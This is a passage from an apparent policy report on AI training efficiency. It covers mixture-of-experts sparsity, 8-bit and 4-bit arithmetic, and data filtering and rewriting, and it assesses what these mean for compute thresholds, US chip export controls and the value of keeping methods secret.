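Using fewer operations lowers the number that a threshold measures, but an actor short of chips cares more about how long the run takes. Sarkar and colleagues found that these two goals favour different designs. For a fixed number of operations, the sparsest model in their range always had the lowest predicted loss. On a simulated cluster of 512 Nvidia B200 chips, however, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse, mainly because of communication and small, inefficient calculations. If the same slowdown applied, a 7× reduction in operations would reduce chip time by about 4×.

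Their best design for 256 chips and 20 days still used only about 4% of its parameters for any given token, so accounting realistically for hardware does not favour a return to dense models. But they predicted that the chips would run at only 12.4% of peak speed with the software they used. At that rate, the same number of operations takes more than three times as many chip-hours as at the 40% assumed in earlier estimates.

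Sparsity also doesn't reduce the memory that the full model needs. According to Nvidia's report, the chips must store every expert's parameters and the data for updating them throughout training, even though most experts are idle for any one token. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 25.6 terabytes for a model the size of V4-Pro. That would fill 320 H100s, leaving no room for intermediate results. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need about 10 H100s. A fairer comparison is between Ling-mini-beta and the dense model it matched. Ling-mini-beta used a seventh of the compute but had nearly three times as many parameters to store.

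This sets a minimum number of chips that an actor needs, which chip-hour estimates don't capture. The minimum is high for a group that can rent only a few hundred chips, but it is less than half of the roughly 760 H100s that the BIS rule on remote access allows. Developers can lower it by moving some data to ordinary computer memory, which slows training. *FoMoE* (2026) describes another option, splitting a run across several sites that each hold only some of the experts.

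### What a follower would need

The basic idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers at Google published a version for language models in 2017. Later Google papers showed how to spread experts across chips and train models with more than a trillion parameters. It is too late to keep any of this secret, but developers of closed models still tend not to disclose how sparse they make their largest models, how they keep routing stable at that scale, and how they schedule the work across thousands of chips.

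Of these, the choice of sparsity is probably the easiest to work out independently. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) lists several public studies of the question, and Tian and colleagues also give formulas for the learning rate and batch size. The studies disagree on some points, such as how wide each expert should be. Tian and colleagues got the best results when each expert was about a sixth as wide as the token vector, whereas Sarkar and colleagues saw little further benefit from making experts narrower than about six-tenths of that width. But a follower could settle such questions with its own experiments. The main tests at Ant Group used budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $420 at the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier, or perhaps three times that if the chips ran less efficiently.

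Knowing how to schedule the work is worth more. Sarkar and colleagues found that throughput varied by up to 3.1× depending on how they divided the work among the same chips. But they released their planning tool, ScalePlan, which correctly identified the five fastest arrangements in every test of their two larger models. Nvidia's library for sparse training is also open.

Secrecy might still protect methods for keeping routing stable in the very largest runs. DeepSeek has published its fixes, but others may have better ones. A group with a few hundred chips has little use for these methods, because it can't train a model large enough to need them. A Chinese laboratory with tens of thousands of chips needs them, but DeepSeek has shown that such a laboratory can develop its own.

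Frontier developers could still keep improvements secret if nobody else has found them yet. Chu and colleagues' 1.22× gain over ordinary sparse models gives a rough idea of how large such an improvement might be, although they work at universities and released their code. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a gain of that size equals about one month of progress.

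## Low-precision arithmetic

Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster and less expensive by using fewer bits for each number. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes smaller circuits than multiplying two 16-bit ones, and the chip has half as much data to move, so it can do about twice as many operations a second. For years, developers trained large models mostly in 16 bits. DeepSeek described a large training run in 8 bits in December 2024, and by mid-2026 Nvidia had trained a model with 550 billion parameters mostly in 4 bits.

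### Number formats

A floating-point number has three parts, much like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits set the power of two, and therefore the range of sizes the format covers. The fraction bits set how many values lie between one power of two and the next.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next value after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.0000001 |
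| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.008 |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The chip has to round everything else to one of these values. Numbers above 6 become 6, and positive numbers below 0.25 become 0. Without some correction, this rounding would ruin training, because many of the numbers involved are tiny. Gradients, which indicate how the algorithm should change each parameter, are especially likely to be tiny.

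### Block scaling

The correction is to divide a group of numbers by a shared scale before rounding and multiply by it afterwards. Software usually picks the scale that makes the largest number in the group equal 6.

In a block with the entries 0.03, 0.11, −0.48 and 0.24, the largest magnitude is 0.48, so the scale is 0.48/6 = 0.08. All four entries are stored with small errors. If the block also contains an outlier of 4.8, the scale rises to 0.8, and 0.03 and 0.11 round to zero.

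| Original | Stored with scale 0.08 | Recovered | Stored with scale 0.8 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.48 | −6 | −0.48 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4.8 | – | – | 6 | 4.8 |

Smaller blocks limit the damage, since an outlier only affects the entries that share its scale. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two 4-bit formats. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 and an 8-bit scale that can also take values between powers of two, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers.

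The finer scale matters even without an outlier. In the first block above, the next power of two up from 0.08 is 0.125. Dividing by 0.125 turns 0.03 into 0.24, which rounds to zero, and −0.48 into −3.84, which rounds to −4, so the block never uses the value 6. NVFP4 uses only slightly more memory than MXFP4, at 4.5 bits per number against 4.25, counting the block scales.

### Other ways to limit rounding errors

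Even small blocks contain outliers, so Nvidia also uses a random Hadamard transform to spread the outliers out before rounding some of the numbers. The transform replaces 16 numbers with 16 different sums and differences of them, each divided by 4. A lone outlier of 4.8 then contributes only 1.2 or −1.2 to each result. Applying the same transform to both sides of a multiplication doesn't change the exact answer.

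Errors can also build up when the chip adds numbers. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and a running total with too few bits loses the small products. DeepSeek found that Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits when adding products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore adds the partial sum to a 32-bit total after every 128 products.

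Ordinary rounding creates a bias as well. If a gradient entry is 0.1 after scaling, rounding to the nearest value gives zero every time, and the parameter never moves. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.1 but makes the error on each number larger. Nvidia found that gradients needed stochastic rounding, but that using it when the model makes its predictions did more harm than good.

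Some parts of the network work poorly with 4-bit numbers, whatever the rounding method. Nvidia's training runs failed when every linear layer, the type that does most of the multiplication, used 4 bits. The last few layers caused the failures, and Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision.

Developers also keep a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because each update is so small that a coarse format would round it away. This limits how much memory low precision saves. In DeepSeek's 8-bit system, the master copy, the accumulated gradients and the optimiser's running averages take about 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 16 for everything in the common setup described earlier. The minimum number of chips needed to train a very large sparse model therefore falls only modestly.

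### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, but no open large model had used it, according to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability, argues that DeepSeek's need to write custom code confirms that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to be economical. The chips could already do the arithmetic, so open developers, at least, were held back by a lack of know-how.

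The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method in detail. The main matrix multiplications use the E4M3 format, with one scale for every 128 activations (the values that pass between layers) and one for every 128 × 128 block of parameters. Earlier methods used E5M2 for gradients because of its wider range, but scaling each small block separately made the extra range unnecessary. The attention calculations, the routers and a few other sensitive parts stay in 16 or 32 bits. DeepSeek also sends tokens to their experts in 8 bits and returns the results in 16 to reduce traffic between chips.

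Before using the method on V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. It trained each on roughly a trillion tokens and compared the loss with a 16-bit version's. The difference stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within the normal random variation between runs. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the multiplications, but the whole run speeds up by less because the other work takes as long as before.

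### Pretraining in 4 bits

In a 2025 study, Nvidia tested whether 4-bit training would remain accurate over a long run by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and once mostly in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% worse for most of training, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when the size of each update shrinks. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It scored slightly higher in mathematics but lower in coding, at 56.7 against 59.5, though Nvidia suspected that noise in the test caused the coding gap.

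Nvidia tested the remedies by continuing to train the 4-bit model from 3.43 trillion tokens with one remedy removed at a time. Removing stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transform or the special scaling of parameters made the loss worse. In a separate comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

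Much larger runs followed in 2026. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a sparse model with 12 billion active parameters that was trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes its successor, which has 55 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, Ultra's pre-training took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times as much as the 4-bit run in the 2025 study.

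Nvidia estimated how much accuracy Ultra lost from 4-bit training without training a second model entirely in 16 bits. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, it copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. But each copy started from parameters that 4-bit training had produced, so this test could miss damage that brief 16-bit training doesn't repair.

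Super showed one sign of such damage. By the end of its pre-training, the gradients for about 7% of its parameters were exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training, and the number returned to normal after a switch to 16 bits. Nvidia attributes the zeros to the 4-bit format, which rounds tiny gradients to zero. Super still performed well on benchmarks, so the practical effect seems small.

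Developing such a recipe without published guidance would take some experimentation. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes on two models, training each for up to a trillion tokens. The best combination reduced the gap with 16-bit training to under 1.2% on a dense model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% on a sparse one with 3 billion active. But weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. With all layers in 4 bits, the dense model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then failed.

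A test long enough to reveal that failure takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or $20,000 at the rental price and speed assumed earlier. That is nearly 50 times the cost of Ant Group's largest main test of sparse designs. Knowing the result in advance is therefore worth more for 4-bit training than for choosing sparsity, although twenty such tests would still cost only about $400,000. In any case, Nvidia has published its recipe and code, which help sell its chips.

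### The 4-bit step in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 also uses 4-bit numbers, but to reduce the memory needed to run the model. In the fine-tuning stage after pre-training, DeepSeek rounds the experts' parameters to MXFP4 and then converts them back to 8 bits for the calculations. Through this technique, called quantization-aware training, the model learns to work with the rounded parameters, so DeepSeek can later run it with 4-bit experts.

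This step does not speed up the training arithmetic, because the multiplications still happen in 8 bits. DeepSeek does save memory traffic by using the 4-bit parameters directly in the part of fine-tuning where the model generates large numbers of answers to learn from. None of this is pre-training in 4 bits, and pre-training used most of V4's compute.

### Effects on compute thresholds

Low precision lets a developer do more training with a small stock of chips, but it doesn't lower a run's FLOP count. It can raise the count if the developer trains on more tokens to make up for lost accuracy, as the 36% figure for MXFP4 shows. The compute-equivalent gain, as defined for other methods, is therefore about 1 or slightly less.

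A threshold is unaffected by precision only if regulators count every operation equally. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) instead counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25 when comparing the cost of running models. This weighting is sensible for comparing costs, but it would create a loophole in a legal threshold, because a developer could perform almost 4 × 10^25 operations in 4 bits and remain under the EU's limit.

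Precision also complicates verification. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long might estimate the training compute by assuming 16-bit arithmetic. That estimate could be too low by a factor of two if the run used 8-bit arithmetic, and by a factor of four or more if it used 4-bit arithmetic.

### Precision in the US chip metric

The US measure of a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP), takes account of precision explicitly:

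TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations. Both rates give a TPP of about 15,800. The original 2022 controls used a similar measure, "bits × TOPS", with a limit of 4,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that measure with TPP because exporters had complained that the rule did not define an "operation".

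Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which makes chips comparable when their makers quote speeds in different formats. But it also leaves the benefit of low precision out of the rating. If halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed, its TPP stays the same, even though the chip can now do twice as much training. Two chips can therefore have the same TPP when only one of them has 4-bit units.

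A data centre at the BIS remote-access limit of 12 million units of TPP can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second in 16 bits, twice that in 8 bits and four times that in 4 bits, provided its chips support these formats and speed up in proportion. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year in 16 bits, just over six months in 8 bits and just over three months in 4 bits.

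These are best cases, because parts of the work stay in higher precision and faster chips are harder to use fully. If 80% of the time in a 16-bit run is spent on multiplications that can move to 4 bits, making them four times as fast speeds up the whole run by only 2.5×. Even so, the licence requirement is the same in all three cases, while the amount of training the chips can do depends on which number formats they support and how skilfully the operator uses them.

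A similar issue arises with the rule that opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to chips below 21,000 TPP and also sets a limit on memory speed. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* points out that AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 20,800, just below the limit. The same TPP limit would allow a chip doing nearly 5,250 trillion 4-bit operations a second. But chipmakers can't design a new product to exploit this, because the rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

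### Why the gain depends on the chip

Knowing how to train in 4 bits is of little use without chips that have 4-bit circuits. The H100, H800 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which has 8-bit units but no 4-bit ones. Storing numbers in 4 bits on these chips saves some memory, but software has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying, so the multiplications run no faster and the conversion adds work. The older A100 also lacks 8-bit floating-point units, so DeepSeek-V3's method would do little for a laboratory with only A100s.

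Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has units for both 4-bit formats. Nvidia's 2025 study gives the peak speeds for two versions:

| Format | Speed relative to 16-bit, GB200 | Speed relative to 16-bit, GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2× | 2× |
| 4-bit | 4× | 6× |

The study measured accuracy rather than training time, so these figures are upper limits on the gain. On the GB300, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit, with numbers a quarter as long, so the chip's TPP is 1.5 times as high in 4 bits as in 16. The export rules use the highest TPP, which therefore reflects part of the improvement in this case.

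Blackwell's practical advantage depends on whether developers use these features. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that advanced Hopper chips offer about 70% of Blackwell's training performance per dollar. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* noted that the gap could widen if US laboratories learned to use 4-bit arithmetic, but found no evidence that any had done so at scale. Nvidia has since shown in its own runs that 4-bit arithmetic works for large models.

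Chip controls already deny a Chinese laboratory with H200s most of the gain from 4-bit training, so keeping the method secret would add little. Secrecy could matter more for a laboratory that rents Blackwell chips abroad or buys smuggled ones, but Nvidia's public code already provides a working method. The controls also do not keep 4-bit hardware out of reach indefinitely, because MXFP4 is an open standard and any chipmaker can build circuits for it.

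## Data-quality methods

Better training data reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and unlike 4-bit arithmetic, it works on any chip. Training on a token takes the same compute whether the token comes from a physics textbook or a cookie notice repeated on thousands of websites. Data-quality methods increase how much the model learns per token, so it needs fewer tokens. Estimates of the reduction range from under 3× to 12×.

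### Cleaning, filtering and mixing web text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how its team turned the archive into a training set. Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that publishes its data and code as well as its models.

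Training on a second copy of a page takes as much compute as training on the first, but the model learns much less from it. Ai2 had 38.7 billion documents after basic filters removed spam and text in other languages. About two-thirds were exact copies of others. Ai2 removed these, then near-copies such as the same article under different headers, which left 9.8 billion documents. A third pass removed passages that recurred across documents, such as menus and footers, which made up another 14% of the text.

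The next step is to pick out the most useful documents with a classifier, a small program that learns from examples to tell good text from ordinary web text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of selecting documents. One of the simplest, a classifier that uses only words and pairs of words, worked best. It worked better than asking a language model whether each page was helpful.

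The choice of good examples greatly affected model performance. Li and colleagues scored models by their average across 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. A model scored 35.7 when the classifier's good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human ratings of text quality were of limited use in choosing data, so a developer has to train models on candidate datasets and compare them.

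A developer also has to decide how much text to take from each source and topic. Ai2's method has three steps:

1. Train many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens in different proportions.
2. For each of a set of tasks, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions.
3. Search for the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

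The resulting mixture had far more science and software text than the web does. In a test with larger, billion-parameter models, it improved the average result, though results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks. Ai2 trains about five small models per source, or 120 for its 24 web topics. Training these models costs about $90 at the rental price and speed assumed earlier, or several times more if such small models use the chips less efficiently.

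The effect of mixing in other sources depends on how the web data was filtered. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to C4, an older web dataset, raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding the same sources to their best filtered dataset lowered it by 1.2 points.

### Rewriting text with a model

Developers can also use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer or more varied forms, such as questions and answers. The new model's training data then contains the same facts in several forms, with less clutter around them. Nemotron-CC, an open dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

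*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 training runs with different kinds of data. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speed-up. Model-generated textbook-style text gave clearly worse results in many subjects when used alone.

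Rewriting training text well takes some skill. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that naive rewriting could bring little benefit or even do harm, and that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the data. The study comes from a company that sells data curation and so has an interest in making the work look difficult. For its V4.1-Flash model, DeepSeek removed the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, which it regarded as a hidden form of duplication.

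Rewriting also uses compute that counts toward the EU's threshold, but it can add only a modest amount. If a 3-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the tokens used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, the rewriting adds roughly 10% to the training compute, because reading and writing each take about two operations per parameter per token.

### Building tasks for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. The data consists of these tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines each task as a problem, an environment to work in and a way of checking the result.

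For programming, DeepSeek starts from popular public code repositories and from sessions in which its employees and partners used its coding agents. One AI agent checks that a project runs, picks a starting point in its history and designs a task with tests. Another sets up the software and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more then attempt the task, and an inspecting agent looks for errors, mismatched tests and ways to cheat. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and the checks are repeated.

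Difficulty matters because the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the algorithm has no difference in correctness to learn from, and most of the compute is wasted.

DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and attributes essentially all the gains at that stage to better tasks and environments. That is plausible, but DeepSeek also did more reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from extra compute.

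### Experiments that change only the data

Gains from data are easy to mistake for gains from algorithms because developers usually change both at once. In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Millidge attributes most of the difference in performance to data, but calls this a judgement from experience.

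DataComp-LM provides a way to test such claims. Li and colleagues fixed the model, code and training settings at five sizes, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, beat FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered dataset, with half as many tokens, so matching FineWeb-Edu would take less than half the tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline matched Llama 2's average score with a seventh of the compute, though Meta's training settings may also have differed. Li and colleagues also removed matching test questions and answer options from the training text, and scores on the two tests they checked did not fall, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain the gains.

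Millidge proposed training both old and new model designs on both old and new data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did this with public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12× efficiency gain and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. Judging by their reported yearly rate, changing both together gave about 15×, less than the roughly 44× from multiplying the separate gains.

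The results probably apply more to small models than to large ones. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Their ten benchmarks were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), another set of matched comparisons, warns that the ranking of datasets could change with a different architecture or training procedure.

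Olmo 3 is a larger-scale but uncontrolled test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that it outperforms the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with 6× fewer tokens. Ettinger and colleagues claim less, describing the 32-billion-parameter model as "narrowing the gap" to Qwen 3 32B. A later version scored higher than Qwen on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) but lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (57.5 against 67.3).

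The gap is clearer before post-training. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scores 54.6 in mathematics and 30.9 in coding, while Qwen 3 8B, which was trained with nearly seven times as much compute, scores 67.2 and 46.2. Since the models did not perform equally well, the ratio of their token counts is not a compute-equivalent gain. Olmo 3 was also partly distilled from other models, including from the written reasoning of QwQ, another Alibaba model, and its token count leaves out the compute that went into those models. Epoch AI therefore treats 6× as an upper bound on what distillation saved.

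### Why one estimate is only 3×

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data selection at 3× or less, but considered the figure so uncertain that they left it out of their main totals. They trained all their models on C4 and relied for dataset comparisons on DataComp-LM, in which most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in efficiency. They also noted the 10× gain claimed for DCLM-Baseline in the same study.

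| Source | Comparison | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Older web datasets | Up to 3× |
| Li and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline against FineWeb-Edu | More than 2× |
| Li and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline against Llama 2's data | About 7× |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | One-third rewritten text against web text alone | 5–10× |
| Patel and Han | Best public data of 2025 against that of 2019 | 12× |

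Much of the disagreement comes from different baselines and periods. Gundlach and colleagues studied progress up to 2023, before DCLM-Baseline existed. Patel and Han started from OpenWebText, a 2019 dataset with only about 9 billion tokens, and ended with a dataset whose makers had trained a classifier to predict which text improves a model.

The measured gain from better data also depends on how researchers measure performance. Loss is a poor basis for comparing datasets because some text is easier to predict than other text, so Li and colleagues and Patel and Han used benchmarks. But benchmarks may exaggerate the gain if developers choose data that resembles the tests. Millidge argues that much recent data does resemble them, and that Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure old forum posts than Qwen3 does.

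A gain of up to 3× therefore seems reasonable for the older web datasets, plus several times more for small models from the filtering methods of 2024 and 2025. None of these figures measures the advantage that secrecy would protect, which is how much better frontier developers' private data is than the best public data.

### How much outsiders can see

Data is probably the easiest part of a training method to hide. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see how many layers and experts it has, because software needs those numbers to run it, but the weights don't list the text it was trained on. Li and colleagues noted that Meta, Mistral and Google had released open-weight models while describing the training data only in general terms, if at all.

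DeepSeek's paper on V4.1-Flash also gives more detail about the architecture and training settings than about the data. It specifies the width of each expert, the learning rate at each stage and the formula for penalising long answers. The model trained on 45 trillion tokens, but the paper describes them in only a few paragraphs. It reports a 7:1 ratio of text to multimodal data and outlines the filtering, but doesn't list the text sources or their shares. The base model came close to V4-Pro on many benchmarks with about a third as many total parameters, which DeepSeek partly credits to better data. The architecture changed too, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement could be reproduced by copying the architecture alone.

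Data is also expensive to reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on environments for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Some of this money goes to doctors, scientists and other experts who write problems and worked answers. A rival that learned how a developer commissions this work would still have to pay for its own. But much of the work goes through outside companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which therefore know something about what their customers want.

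An employee who moves to another laboratory can take the methods for selecting text much more easily than the text itself. A data mixture is a short list of proportions, and the main idea behind DCLM-Baseline's filter fits in a sentence, so the employee could remember both.

### Open data

It is largely too late to keep data-quality methods for ordinary web text secret. Every dataset in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so anyone can already get the 12× gain they measured. Li and colleagues released 240 trillion tokens of raw text, a filtered set of 3.8 trillion and the code for processing them. Ai2 has since released the 6-trillion-token mixture for Olmo 3, along with a larger pool of cleaned text and its tools for removing duplicates.

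A follower can also improve on public data cheaply. At the smallest size in DataComp-LM, a test takes 26 hours on one H100, which costs about $52 at $2 an hour. Across ten methods, results at that size correlated well with results for 6.9-billion-parameter models (r = 0.84). Finding a better filter therefore takes far less compute than finding out whether a 4-bit recipe fails after 300 billion tokens.

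Public data is less adequate for the largest training runs. DCLM-Baseline has about a ninth as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were also weaker in code and mathematics. A laboratory training at V4-Pro's scale needs looser filters, more synthetic text or new sources, and could learn from how a frontier developer handles the shortage. A group that can afford to train only a 7-billion-parameter model already has enough good text.

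Developers have more to keep secret in post-training. Ai2 has published tasks and training code for this stage too, and anyone can build programming tasks from public repositories. But records of where a model fails in real work come from its users, and problems commissioned from experts don't appear in a web crawl. Developers can keep both private while releasing the model and its architecture.

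## Whether efficiency gains help actors with little compute

The developers with the most chips can also use a published efficiency method, so it may give a laboratory with little compute a more capable model without bringing it closer to the leaders. A method may also save very little compute in a small training run. Both points bear on the second premise in the case for secrecy, that efficiency methods save compute at the scale where actors with few chips train.

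### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b, and the developer's methods turn that budget into performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Over time, hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so actors who were already ahead advance further.

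The access effect can be very large. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the chips better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the better algorithms and data, about 40× together, reduce the number of operations needed for training.

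To compare the two effects, suppose that a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese laboratory with 10^25 and a small group with 10^24. The small group could get this much from 300 H100s in three months, for about $1.3 million at the rental price assumed earlier. All three use the same methods, which improve 10× a year, and none of them buys more compute. Their effective compute, in FLOP at today's efficiency, is then:

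| Actor | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| Chinese laboratory | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Small group | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |

The laboratory is still a factor of ten behind the leader after two years, and will be after twenty. But within one year it can train a model as good as the leader's current one, and the small group can do so within two. An actor can therefore reach a fixed dangerous level without catching the leader. A government worried about the military balance may care mostly about the gap with the leader. If the worry is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, the fixed level matters more, because such a model is dangerous even if better ones exist elsewhere.

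Leaders have in fact been increasing their compute quickly. This widens the gap but doesn't change when the others reach the leader's current level.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a capability a "critical period", which governments and developers can use to prepare defences. Secrecy could lengthen this period. If it meant that outsiders' methods improved 3× a year instead of 10×, it would delay the laboratory by 1.1 years, as calculated earlier, and the small group by 2.2 years. In this model, secrecy causes the longest delays for the actors with the least compute.

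The model leaves out some routes to a capability. Pilz and colleagues note that an actor can also download a released model or steal one. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which would now cost about $140. Keeping efficiency methods secret would do little to stop an actor from training a specialised model that cheap.

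The more serious problem is the assumption that a method gives the same gain at every scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2025 study, the source of the earlier definition of compute-equivalent gain. They first took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

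| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode the position of each token (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05× |

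These gains are small, and they overlap. When the team reversed four post-2017 changes at once, the difference was only 1.33×, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55×. Similarly, they measured a 7.9× gain for the whole move from an LSTM, the older kind of network, to a modern transformer, against a predicted 21.7×. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

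An efficiency gain of 7.9× is far below the 22,000× that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for roughly the same period. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

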